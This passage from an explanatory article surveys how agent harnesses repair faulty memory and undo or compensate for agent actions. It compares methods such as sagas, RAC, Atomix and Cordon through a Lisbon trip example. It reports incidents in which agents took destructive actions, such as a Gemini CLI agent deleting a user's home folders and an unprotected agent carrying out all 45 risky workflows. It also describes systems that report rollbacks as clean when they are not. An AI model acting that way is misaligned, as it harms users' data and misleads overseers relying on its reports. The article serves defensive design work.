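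The method's check for other support is lenient. For example, it keeps a whole plan that sets both a destination and a budget even if a sound source supports only the destination. Of 143 records derived from affected steps, it found support for 141 and took none out of use. So in practice, it repaired memory mainly by deleting the records already known to be faulty and regenerating what had produced them.

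Wang, Yu and colleagues also assume that the harness has logged every link and that someone has already found the fault. They ran each configuration only once. Like restoring a checkpoint, their method can't undo outside effects such as a hotel booking.

#### Not every dependent record is wrong

Tracing what depends on an error can flag far more than needs repair. Suppose an agent concludes that a trip can go ahead because two hotels have rooms. If the record for one hotel turns out to be wrong, the conclusion depends on a false fact but is still true, because the other hotel has rooms.

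In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how often conclusions based on a wrong fact are themselves wrong. A simulated supply-chain assistant received 24 facts, six of them wrong, and stored conclusions based on them. An audit later corrected each wrong fact. With a DeepSeek model, 2,630 conclusions depended on the wrong facts (counting a conclusion once for each correction that affected it), but only 682 of them, or 26%, were wrong.

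On questions that a wrong conclusion could affect, correcting only the original fact gave 90.7% accuracy, and also removing the outdated conclusion raised it to 99.6%. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) found a similar problem in memory systems that don't track what depends on each piece of information. After a piece of information became invalid, between 92.4% and 99.7% of later actions still relied on it.

According to Chae and colleagues, it's enough to record the facts that guarantee a conclusion. In the hotel example, one hotel with rooms is sufficient, so the harness could log that link and omit the other. The conclusion then needs rechecking only if the logged hotel's record changes. When a language model chose which links to log, those links led to only about half of all dependent conclusions in the longest chains, but to at least 95% of the wrong ones. The same number of links chosen at random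 led to about two thirds of the wrong ones.

How much work this saves depends on how much redundancy there is. On a public benchmark of linked questions, where each answer depends on the one before, at least 94% of the dependent conclusions changed after a correction, so nearly all needed repair. With DeepSeek, choosing the links used about 100,000 tokens per simulation and saved about 2,500. The corrections in these tests also arrived automatically and on schedule. When Chae and colleagues lengthened the wait before an audit from 2 steps to 20, more conclusions came to depend on each error, and correcting only the source fell further behind a full repair.

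### How exposure grows with detection delay

A rough calculation shows why the wait matters. What follows is reasoning from invented numbers, not a research finding.

Suppose the agent overwrites a correct preference with a wrong one, and r runs a day read it. If someone discovers the mistake after D days, the number of runs exposed to it is

r × D.

If the workflow runs four times a day and the problem is discovered on day 20, there have been 80 runs. Some may be unaffected because the agent ignored the preference or didn't need it, but someone has to check all 80 to find out.

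Suppose also that the harness backs up the memory every night and keeps each backup for 14 days. The last backup with the original preference expires on day 14, so by day 20 every remaining backup contains the wrong preference. Suppose half of the runs book a hotel based on the record, and each hotel allows free cancellation for three days.

| Discovery | Runs exposed | Backup with the original preference | Hotel bookings still free to cancel |
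|---|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | 8 | Yes, but restoring it loses 2 days of other changes | 4 of 4 |
| Day 10 | 40 | Yes, but restoring it loses 10 days of other changes | 6 of 20 |
| Day 20 | 80 | No | 6 of 40 |
| Day 60 | 240 | No | 6 of 120 |

The action is the same in every row, but whether anyone can reverse it in practice depends on the detection delay as well as on the action itself. ClickHouse users face the same problem on a shorter timescale, because they have eight minutes to restore a deleted table. Detection delays in Wu's study ranged from 13 hours to 60 days, so some would have fallen well within a 14-day backup period and others far outside it.

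Copying makes the exposure grow faster than r × D. Suppose later runs read every wrong record four times a day, and each reading has a 5% chance of producing a new one. The number of wrong records then grows by 20% a day. After 20 days there are about 1.2²⁰ ≈ 38 of them, and runs have read a wrong record about 750 times, instead of the 80 times they would have without copying. This is a pessimistic case. Real growth would slow down because an agent does a limited number of runs a day and each retrieval returns only some of the copies. Even so, finding the original record may no longer be enough by day 20.

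The harness's logs also expire. If the harness keeps records of what each run read for only seven days, then on day 20 the records from the first 13 days are gone, and 52 of the 80 runs cannot be repaired by tracing dependencies, however good the method.

Backups and logs need to last longer than it usually takes to discover an error, or someone has to check for errors more often. Suppose a person reviews the stored preferences once a week and each time has a 50% chance of spotting a wrong one, such as "prefers airport hotels". If two reviews take place before the last clean backup expires, the chance that both miss it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. With two reviews a week, there are four in the same period, and the chance that all of them miss it is about 6%. These figures assume that the reviews are independent. The real chances are probably higher, because a reviewer who found the preference plausible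 on Monday will probably find it plausible on Thursday.

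## Undoing, compensating and holding back actions

Finding a wrong hotel booking on day 2 helps only if someone can still undo it or compensate for it. *Undoing* an action returns the state to exactly what it was before. *Compensating* for an action means taking a new one, such as issuing a refund, that leaves the state different but acceptable. In the notation of the first section, undoing aₖ restores xₖ, while compensating for it leads to some other state that meets the task's conditions.

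### What can be reversed in the Lisbon booking

| | Steps in the Lisbon run | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Can be erased | The fare in the model's input; the unpaid seat hold; saved preferences that no later run has read | Nothing that matters to the traveller |
| Can only be offset | The hotel booking; the card charge | A $60 fee; a charge and a refund on the statement |
| Can be neither | The confirmation email | A message that the traveller may already have acted on |

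A step can move down this table as the workflow proceeds. For example, once the agent pays, the seat hold becomes a ticket, which the airline may refund only in part. An operation's name also isn't enough to place it in the table, as the deletion at PocketOS showed.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) turns these distinctions into a score between 0 and 1. A person labels each tool with one of five relations: its action has an exact opposite, has an opposite that works only while some condition holds, can be compensated at a loss, permanently uses something up, or has an effect outside the system. The first two score up to 1, the third scores less, depending on the damage that remains, and the last two score 0. A sequence of actions gets the score of its lowest-scoring step.

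Suppose a developer sets the loss on the Lisbon hotel to the fee divided by the price, 60/360 ≈ 0.17. The booking then scores 0.83. The email scores 0, and so does any sequence that contains it.

### Why restoring the agent isn't enough

A checkpoint protects the agent's own record. In *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host*, Jia, Zeng and colleagues (2026) caused a failure in each of 197 tasks. An agent that ran in a single process lost its session every time, while one that kept its record outside any single process never did.

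But a restored agent may repeat its outside actions, like the second hotel booking in the first section. Mohammadi and colleagues measured the same problem with email. They ran 500 trials in which the harness would have to abandon the work, so an email should not have gone out. There were 100 trials for each of five causes: a failed tool, a timeout, outdated information, a rejected plan and a failed validation check. A harness that restored a checkpoint and replayed the work sent the email in all 200 trials with a failed tool or a timeout, where the replay made the call again, and in none of the others.

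### Running a task backwards

Database transactions can undo a group of changes together, but they suit short tasks. An airline won't lock its seats while an agent thinks about hotels. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the *saga* for longer tasks. As Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, a saga splits the task into smaller transactions T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, each with a compensating step C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ. If step k fails, the saga runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order:

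T₁, …, Tₖ₋₁, Cₖ₋₁, …, C₁.

| Step | Compensation |
|---|---|
| T₁: hold the flight | C₁: release the seat |
| T₂: book the hotel | C₂: cancel the room, for $60 |
| T₃: charge the card | C₃: refund $780 |
| T₄: email the confirmation | C₄: email a correction |

If the hotel refuses the booking, only T₁ has happened, so the harness releases the seat and the traveller has lost nothing. If the hotel accepts the booking but cancels it as overbooked just after the card charge, the harness refunds the $780, finds no room left to cancel and releases the seat. It works in reverse order because later steps use the results of earlier ones. For instance, a refund request may have to quote the flight booking, so that booking should still exist when the harness sends the request.

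If the hotel cancels after the email has gone out, C₄ can only send a second message. In the email test by Mohammadi and colleagues, a saga sent 400 of the 500 unwanted emails. It sent none in the 100 trials where a validation check rejected the work in advance.

Compensations can fail too. If each one works 95% of the time, independently of the others, C₁, C₂ and C₃ all work in 0.95³ ≈ 86% of cases. A refund that times out may or may not have gone through, just like a charge that times out, so it needs its own request identifier. The harness should at least record what it couldn't reverse. In another test, Mohammadi and colleagues made compensations fail 30% of the time, which left something unresolved in 43 of 600 transactions. Their system, Atomix, reported all 43. A version without this reporting recorded all 600 of its transactions as clean, although 36 weren't.

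A saga also can't reverse what other people have done in the meantime, because they can see the result of each step as soon as it finishes. The traveller may have bought a non-refundable train ticket to go with the flight. The hotel may have turned away someone who wanted the last room before the booking was cancelled.

Undoing an agent's action can even destroy other people's work. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026), a review of recovery in 50 agent systems, describes a user of the coding agent Aider who ran its undo command on a bad edit. The command also removed the user's own changes, which they had not yet committed to version control.

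### How Robust Agent Compensation chooses the steps

The developer of a fixed workflow can write every compensation beforehand. When the model chooses the steps, nobody knows which ones will need reversing. Robust Agent Compensation, or RAC, therefore works out the reversal from a log:

1. The harness records every tool call with its inputs and its result.
2. If a call fails and the error looks temporary, RAC retries it. If that doesn't work, a language model suggests an alternative call.
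3. If the alternative fails as well, RAC arranges the completed calls so that it reverses each one before the calls it relied on.
4. For each call, RAC looks for a compensating tool in the developer's settings, then in the tool's own description. If neither names one, a language model chooses.
5. RAC fills in the inputs from earlier results, such as the hotel's confirmation number, and runs the compensation. It then adds a summary of what happened to the model's input.

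After the last step, the model continues with an accurate account of what is left. But if RAC can't find a compensating tool, it treats the original call as having no side effects, a simplification that Perera and colleagues acknowledge. In the Lisbon run, it could therefore skip the email and report a complete rollback. In their published procedure, a failed compensation also ends the rollback with an error report, so any earlier steps are not undone.

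Perera and colleagues compared RAC with an ordinary agent, the same agent with written instructions for recovery, and SagaLLM, in which a language model plans the task and its compensations in advance. Most tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the task description listed the possible failures, nearly every method succeeded on scheduling and logistics problems, which left little room for RAC to improve the results. The researchers then wrote three tasks with failures that the description didn't mention, and ran each task three times.

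| Unannounced failure | Ordinary agent | With recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine breaks down temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| A machine breaks down permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings fails, so the agent must cancel the other two | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

RAC took an average of 18 to 74 seconds on these tasks, and SagaLLM took 173 to 532, because each unexpected event could make it plan again. When the researchers removed SagaLLM's limits for one test, it made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations and used 5 million tokens before it gave up. They had to repair SagaLLM's published code to run it, so its results may not show what the original could do.

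Three runs are too few to rank the methods with confidence, and the results depended on the model. With GPT-5.4, the ordinary agent also handled the permanent breakdown in all three runs. No method, including RAC, succeeded even once at the flight bookings, the task most like the Lisbon trip.

On customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, RAC was about as fast as the ordinary agent in two of the three areas. In the third, telecom support, RAC took 58 seconds per task and the ordinary agent took 16. Much of the difference is probably because RAC completed 99% of the telecom tasks, while the ordinary agent completed 1%.

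### How Atomix delays settlement

Compensation begins after an effect exists. Atomix instead holds back the effects that it couldn't reverse later. The developer first writes a short description of each tool, stating which resources it touches and how reversible it is. Atomix then treats a group of actions that belong together as one transaction:

1. *Execute.* Reversible actions, such as booking the hotel, run at once. Atomix keeps an irreversible request, such as the email, and returns a message to the agent that the request is in a queue.
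2. *Seal.* When every call has finished, the harness closes the list of what the transaction has read and changed. Any later addition aborts the transaction.
3. *Check for earlier work.* Each resource has a *frontier*, a marker showing the time up to which all earlier work on it has finished. The transaction can proceed only if

   frontier(r) ≥ e for every resource r it has read or changed,

   where e is the time of its latest recorded action. This prevents one agent from changing the address on an order while another is cancelling it.
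4. *Settle.* Atomix checks that no other transaction has changed what this one read, and runs any validation the developer has added. If all is well, it sends the email. Otherwise, it discards the email and compensates for the bookings in reverse order.

If the hotel reports its overbooking before the last step, the harness can abort without sending the false confirmation. A higher fare is harder to catch because Atomix tracks only changes made through its own transactions. If the airline raises the fare from $420 to $560, the transaction still commits unless the developer's validation rechecks the fare. When Mohammadi and colleagues tested 22 transactions with invalid content, Atomix committed all 22 without such validation and none with it.

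The researchers compared Atomix with simplified versions of older methods, which they built into the same harness. One of these methods, *try-confirm-cancel*, reserves everything first and confirms it at the end. The first test in the table used 30 runs of τ-bench retail tasks with GPT-4.1, with faults in 30% of tool calls. A run counted as clean if it completed the task and left no duplicates or unreversed changes. The last test was a simulation in which four agents changed two shared orders and sent confirmations, with the same fault rate.

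| Method | Clean retail runs | Unwanted emails sent (of 500) | Clean runs with shared orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57% | 0 | 65% |
| Checkpoint and replay | 53% | 200 | 25% |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 3% | 0 | 63% |
| Saga | 7% | 400 | 24% |
| No protection | 0% | 500 | 17% |

Checkpoints did about as well as Atomix on the retail tasks, and a larger comparison, with 114 runs of each, also found no clear difference. One possible reason is that τ-bench's simulated shop ran in the same process as the agent, so the checkpoint may have restored the shop as well, which wouldn't be possible with a real shop.

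Try-confirm-cancel also stopped every unwanted email and nearly matched Atomix on the shared orders. Its drawback there was that developers had to write about 50 lines of code per tool instead of 17.

Atomix added 7.7 microseconds per step, far less than a tool call takes. Fault-free retail runs took 164 seconds with it and 171 without it, so there was no visible slowdown.

These results depend on correct labels. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately mislabeled the email, 300 of the 500 unwanted emails went out. Atomix also can't guarantee that two irreversible actions succeed together, because it has to release them one after the other. If the harness holds back both the card charge and the email, it should release the charge first, so that no email confirms the trip if the card is declined.

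### How Cordon stages outside effects

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, are more concerned with runs in which each step looks acceptable but the combination doesn't. In their example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message for a team channel. Cordon handles such a run as follows:

1. It applies changes to files in a separate copy of the workspace. The agent can read its own changes there, but nobody else sees them.
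2. It places messages and other outside actions in an *outbox*, together with a record of the earlier results that went into them.
3. At the end, it validates the whole run. It could find, for instance, that the team message draws on a log containing a secret, even if the key itself no longer appears in the text.
4. If the run passes, Cordon copies the file changes into the real workspace and releases the outbox. If it fails, Cordon discards both. It can also hold a single action until a person approves it.

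The condition for making a transaction T permanent is

commit(T) implies valid(T, Cₜ) and staged(E) and recoverable(W, D).

Cₜ is the user's intent, the agent's authority and the policy at time t. E is the set of outside effects, which must still be in the outbox. W and D are the writes and deletions, which Cordon must still be able to reverse.

The researchers wrote 45 risky workflows, such as a clean-up command that deletes a very large number of files, and tested each against one of nine existing kinds of defence, including output filters and sandboxes. An unprotected agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro carried out the harmful effect in all 45. The existing defences prevented 14, detected 5 too late and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45.

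Each workflow faced only one of the nine defences, so the 14 isn't their combined score. The researchers also designed the risks around what a check on the whole transaction can detect. On harmless tasks from two standard benchmarks, success rates were about the same with and without Cordon, so it wasn't simply blocking everything.

| Approval policy on the 45 risky workflows | Mean time per task, including approval |
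|---|---|
| No Cordon | 25.6 seconds |
| Reject every risky action | 23.6 seconds |
| Approve some and reject others | 31.1 seconds |
| Approve every risky action | 31.4 seconds |

Excluding the wait for approval, runs with Cordon were about a quarter faster than runs without it, mainly because Cordon stopped dangerous work early. An agent doing nothing wrong wouldn't get that saving. Cordon's own processing took up 22% to 23% of the running time, excluding approval, which is a better guide to its overhead.

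In 15 trials of failed coding work, Cordon restored the workspace files in a median of 4 milliseconds, left no changes behind and let the task resume every time. Git's ordinary restore command left a median of 73 differences and never let the task resume.

The outbox works better for an agent that edits files and then sends a message than for one that makes bookings. If Cordon staged the Lisbon seat hold as an outside action, the agent would get no booking reference and wouldn't know whether a seat was available. Atomix avoids this by letting reversible bookings through, but the airline and the hotel then see them before the transaction has settled.

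### What agents offer in practice

Few users have any of these mechanisms. Hapuarachchi examined public evidence up to 9 November 2026 on 26 coding-agent harnesses, 12 systems for running agents over long periods and 12 research systems. None of the 38 systems in practical use offered saga-style compensation. Two cleaned up their own records after a failure, but not the agent's effects on outside systems. Most tried to prevent damage through human approval and isolated environments, or to restore local files.

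Hapuarachchi found no public reports of use outside tests for 11 of the 12 research systems, including Atomix and RAC. Hapuarachchi is one of RAC's developers, but this finding does not favour RAC.

The review found 128 reports in which someone had used a recovery feature in a real run. The run recovered fully in 19, partly in 54 and not at all in 45, and the outcome of the other 10 was unclear. Resuming from a checkpoint led to a full recovery in 1 of 27 reports, and undoing the agent's changes led to one in 1 of 15. For example, a user of the coding agent Kilo Code found that its revert command undid the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents. Logs were more useful, with 7 full recoveries and no outright failures in 25 reports, because people could use them to work out what had happened and fix the problem themselves.

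Of 22 reports involving human approval, 7 described full recoveries and 9 described failures. One Gemini CLI user clicked "allow always" to get past a stuck installation, and the agent then ran a command that deleted their home folders.

These figures aren't failure rates, because in 98 of the 128 cases the only evidence was a GitHub issue, and people file issues when something breaks. Language models made the first classifications, and Hapuarachchi alone checked the final ones. The absence of compensation is the firmer finding, although "absence" here means only that the search didn't find the feature.

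Most of these systems therefore leave the user relying on backups, which can also fail. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a television series, *The Challenge Sverige*. According to a summary of that report, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), the production company had given the agent access to its server, and many hundreds of days of work were gone. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a technical breakdown. Gil (2026) noted in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* that the claim about AI came from unnamed sources.

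TV4 then investigated and found that human error had caused the deletion, with no AI involved, as Priestley (2026) reported in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. The case therefore shouldn't count as an agent failure, but it does show what can happen when a backup fails. The editors had to cut the series again from the raw footage, and a premiere planned for 22 November moved to 2027. Before a harness treats deletion as reversible because a backup exists, someone needs to test the backup by restoring from it.

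### Does holding back defeat the purpose?

People use agents largely because they are fast, so a harness that makes agents wait could remove much of their value. The measurements suggest that the checking itself takes little time. In the Lisbon run, holding the email until the end would delay it by a few seconds, which the traveller would not notice.

A person may take much longer to approve an action than Cordon's tests suggest, because those tests followed preset approval policies and approval added only about 12 seconds per task. A manager in a meeting could take hours to approve the card charge, and the fare might rise in the meantime, making the earlier price check less reliable. Later steps would also lack information such as the payment reference, which doesn't exist until the card is charged. The seat hold works better, particularly if it also fixes the price, because the airline,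 rather than the agent's harness, keeps the booking pending.

Refusing every action that is hard to undo or compensate for can make an agent fail tasks as well as slow it down. Kang and colleagues tested this rule on τ²-bench with six models in three areas of customer service, blocking actions that scored below 0.80. The rule raised the average scores of four weaker models on airline tasks by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it helped in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and area. In retail, gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so some of the loss may have come with safety gains that the benchmark doesn't record. Still, a rule that blocks the Lisbon email because nobody can unsend it also blocks every correct confirmation email.

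The objection therefore applies strongly to approving or blocking each irreversible action, but only weakly to delaying those few actions until the rest of the run has succeeded.

### Effects that no transaction catches

A transaction checks a change against the conditions at commit time. If the agent has booked 15 May instead of 14 May, a validation step can compare the booking with the traveller's request and stop the change from committing. Other changes are valid at time t but become harmful later. In Cordon's notation, valid(T, Cₜ) is true, but the same change would be invalid under the conditions a month later.

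The saved preference for airport hotels is one example, because nothing conflicts with it until a later run applies it to a different trip. Another is a monthly job that empties an unused folder. It would pass every check when scheduled, even if a colleague started keeping files there two weeks later.

Holding such changes back for longer would rarely help, because errors can go unnoticed for weeks, as in Wu's study, and an agent that waited that long to save a preference would be useless. Once a change has committed, the agent can only compensate for it in the ways described above, and fewer of these tend to be available the longer the error goes undetected.

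Some of these effects can be checked again just before they happen. Each time it runs, the monthly job could look for recently used files before deleting anything, and it could move the folder's contents to a recoverable location instead of erasing them. A saved preference has no set time for such a check, because it takes effect whenever a model reads it. The harness can store the preference together with the trip it came from, so that a later run has some chance of detecting that the preference doesn't apply.
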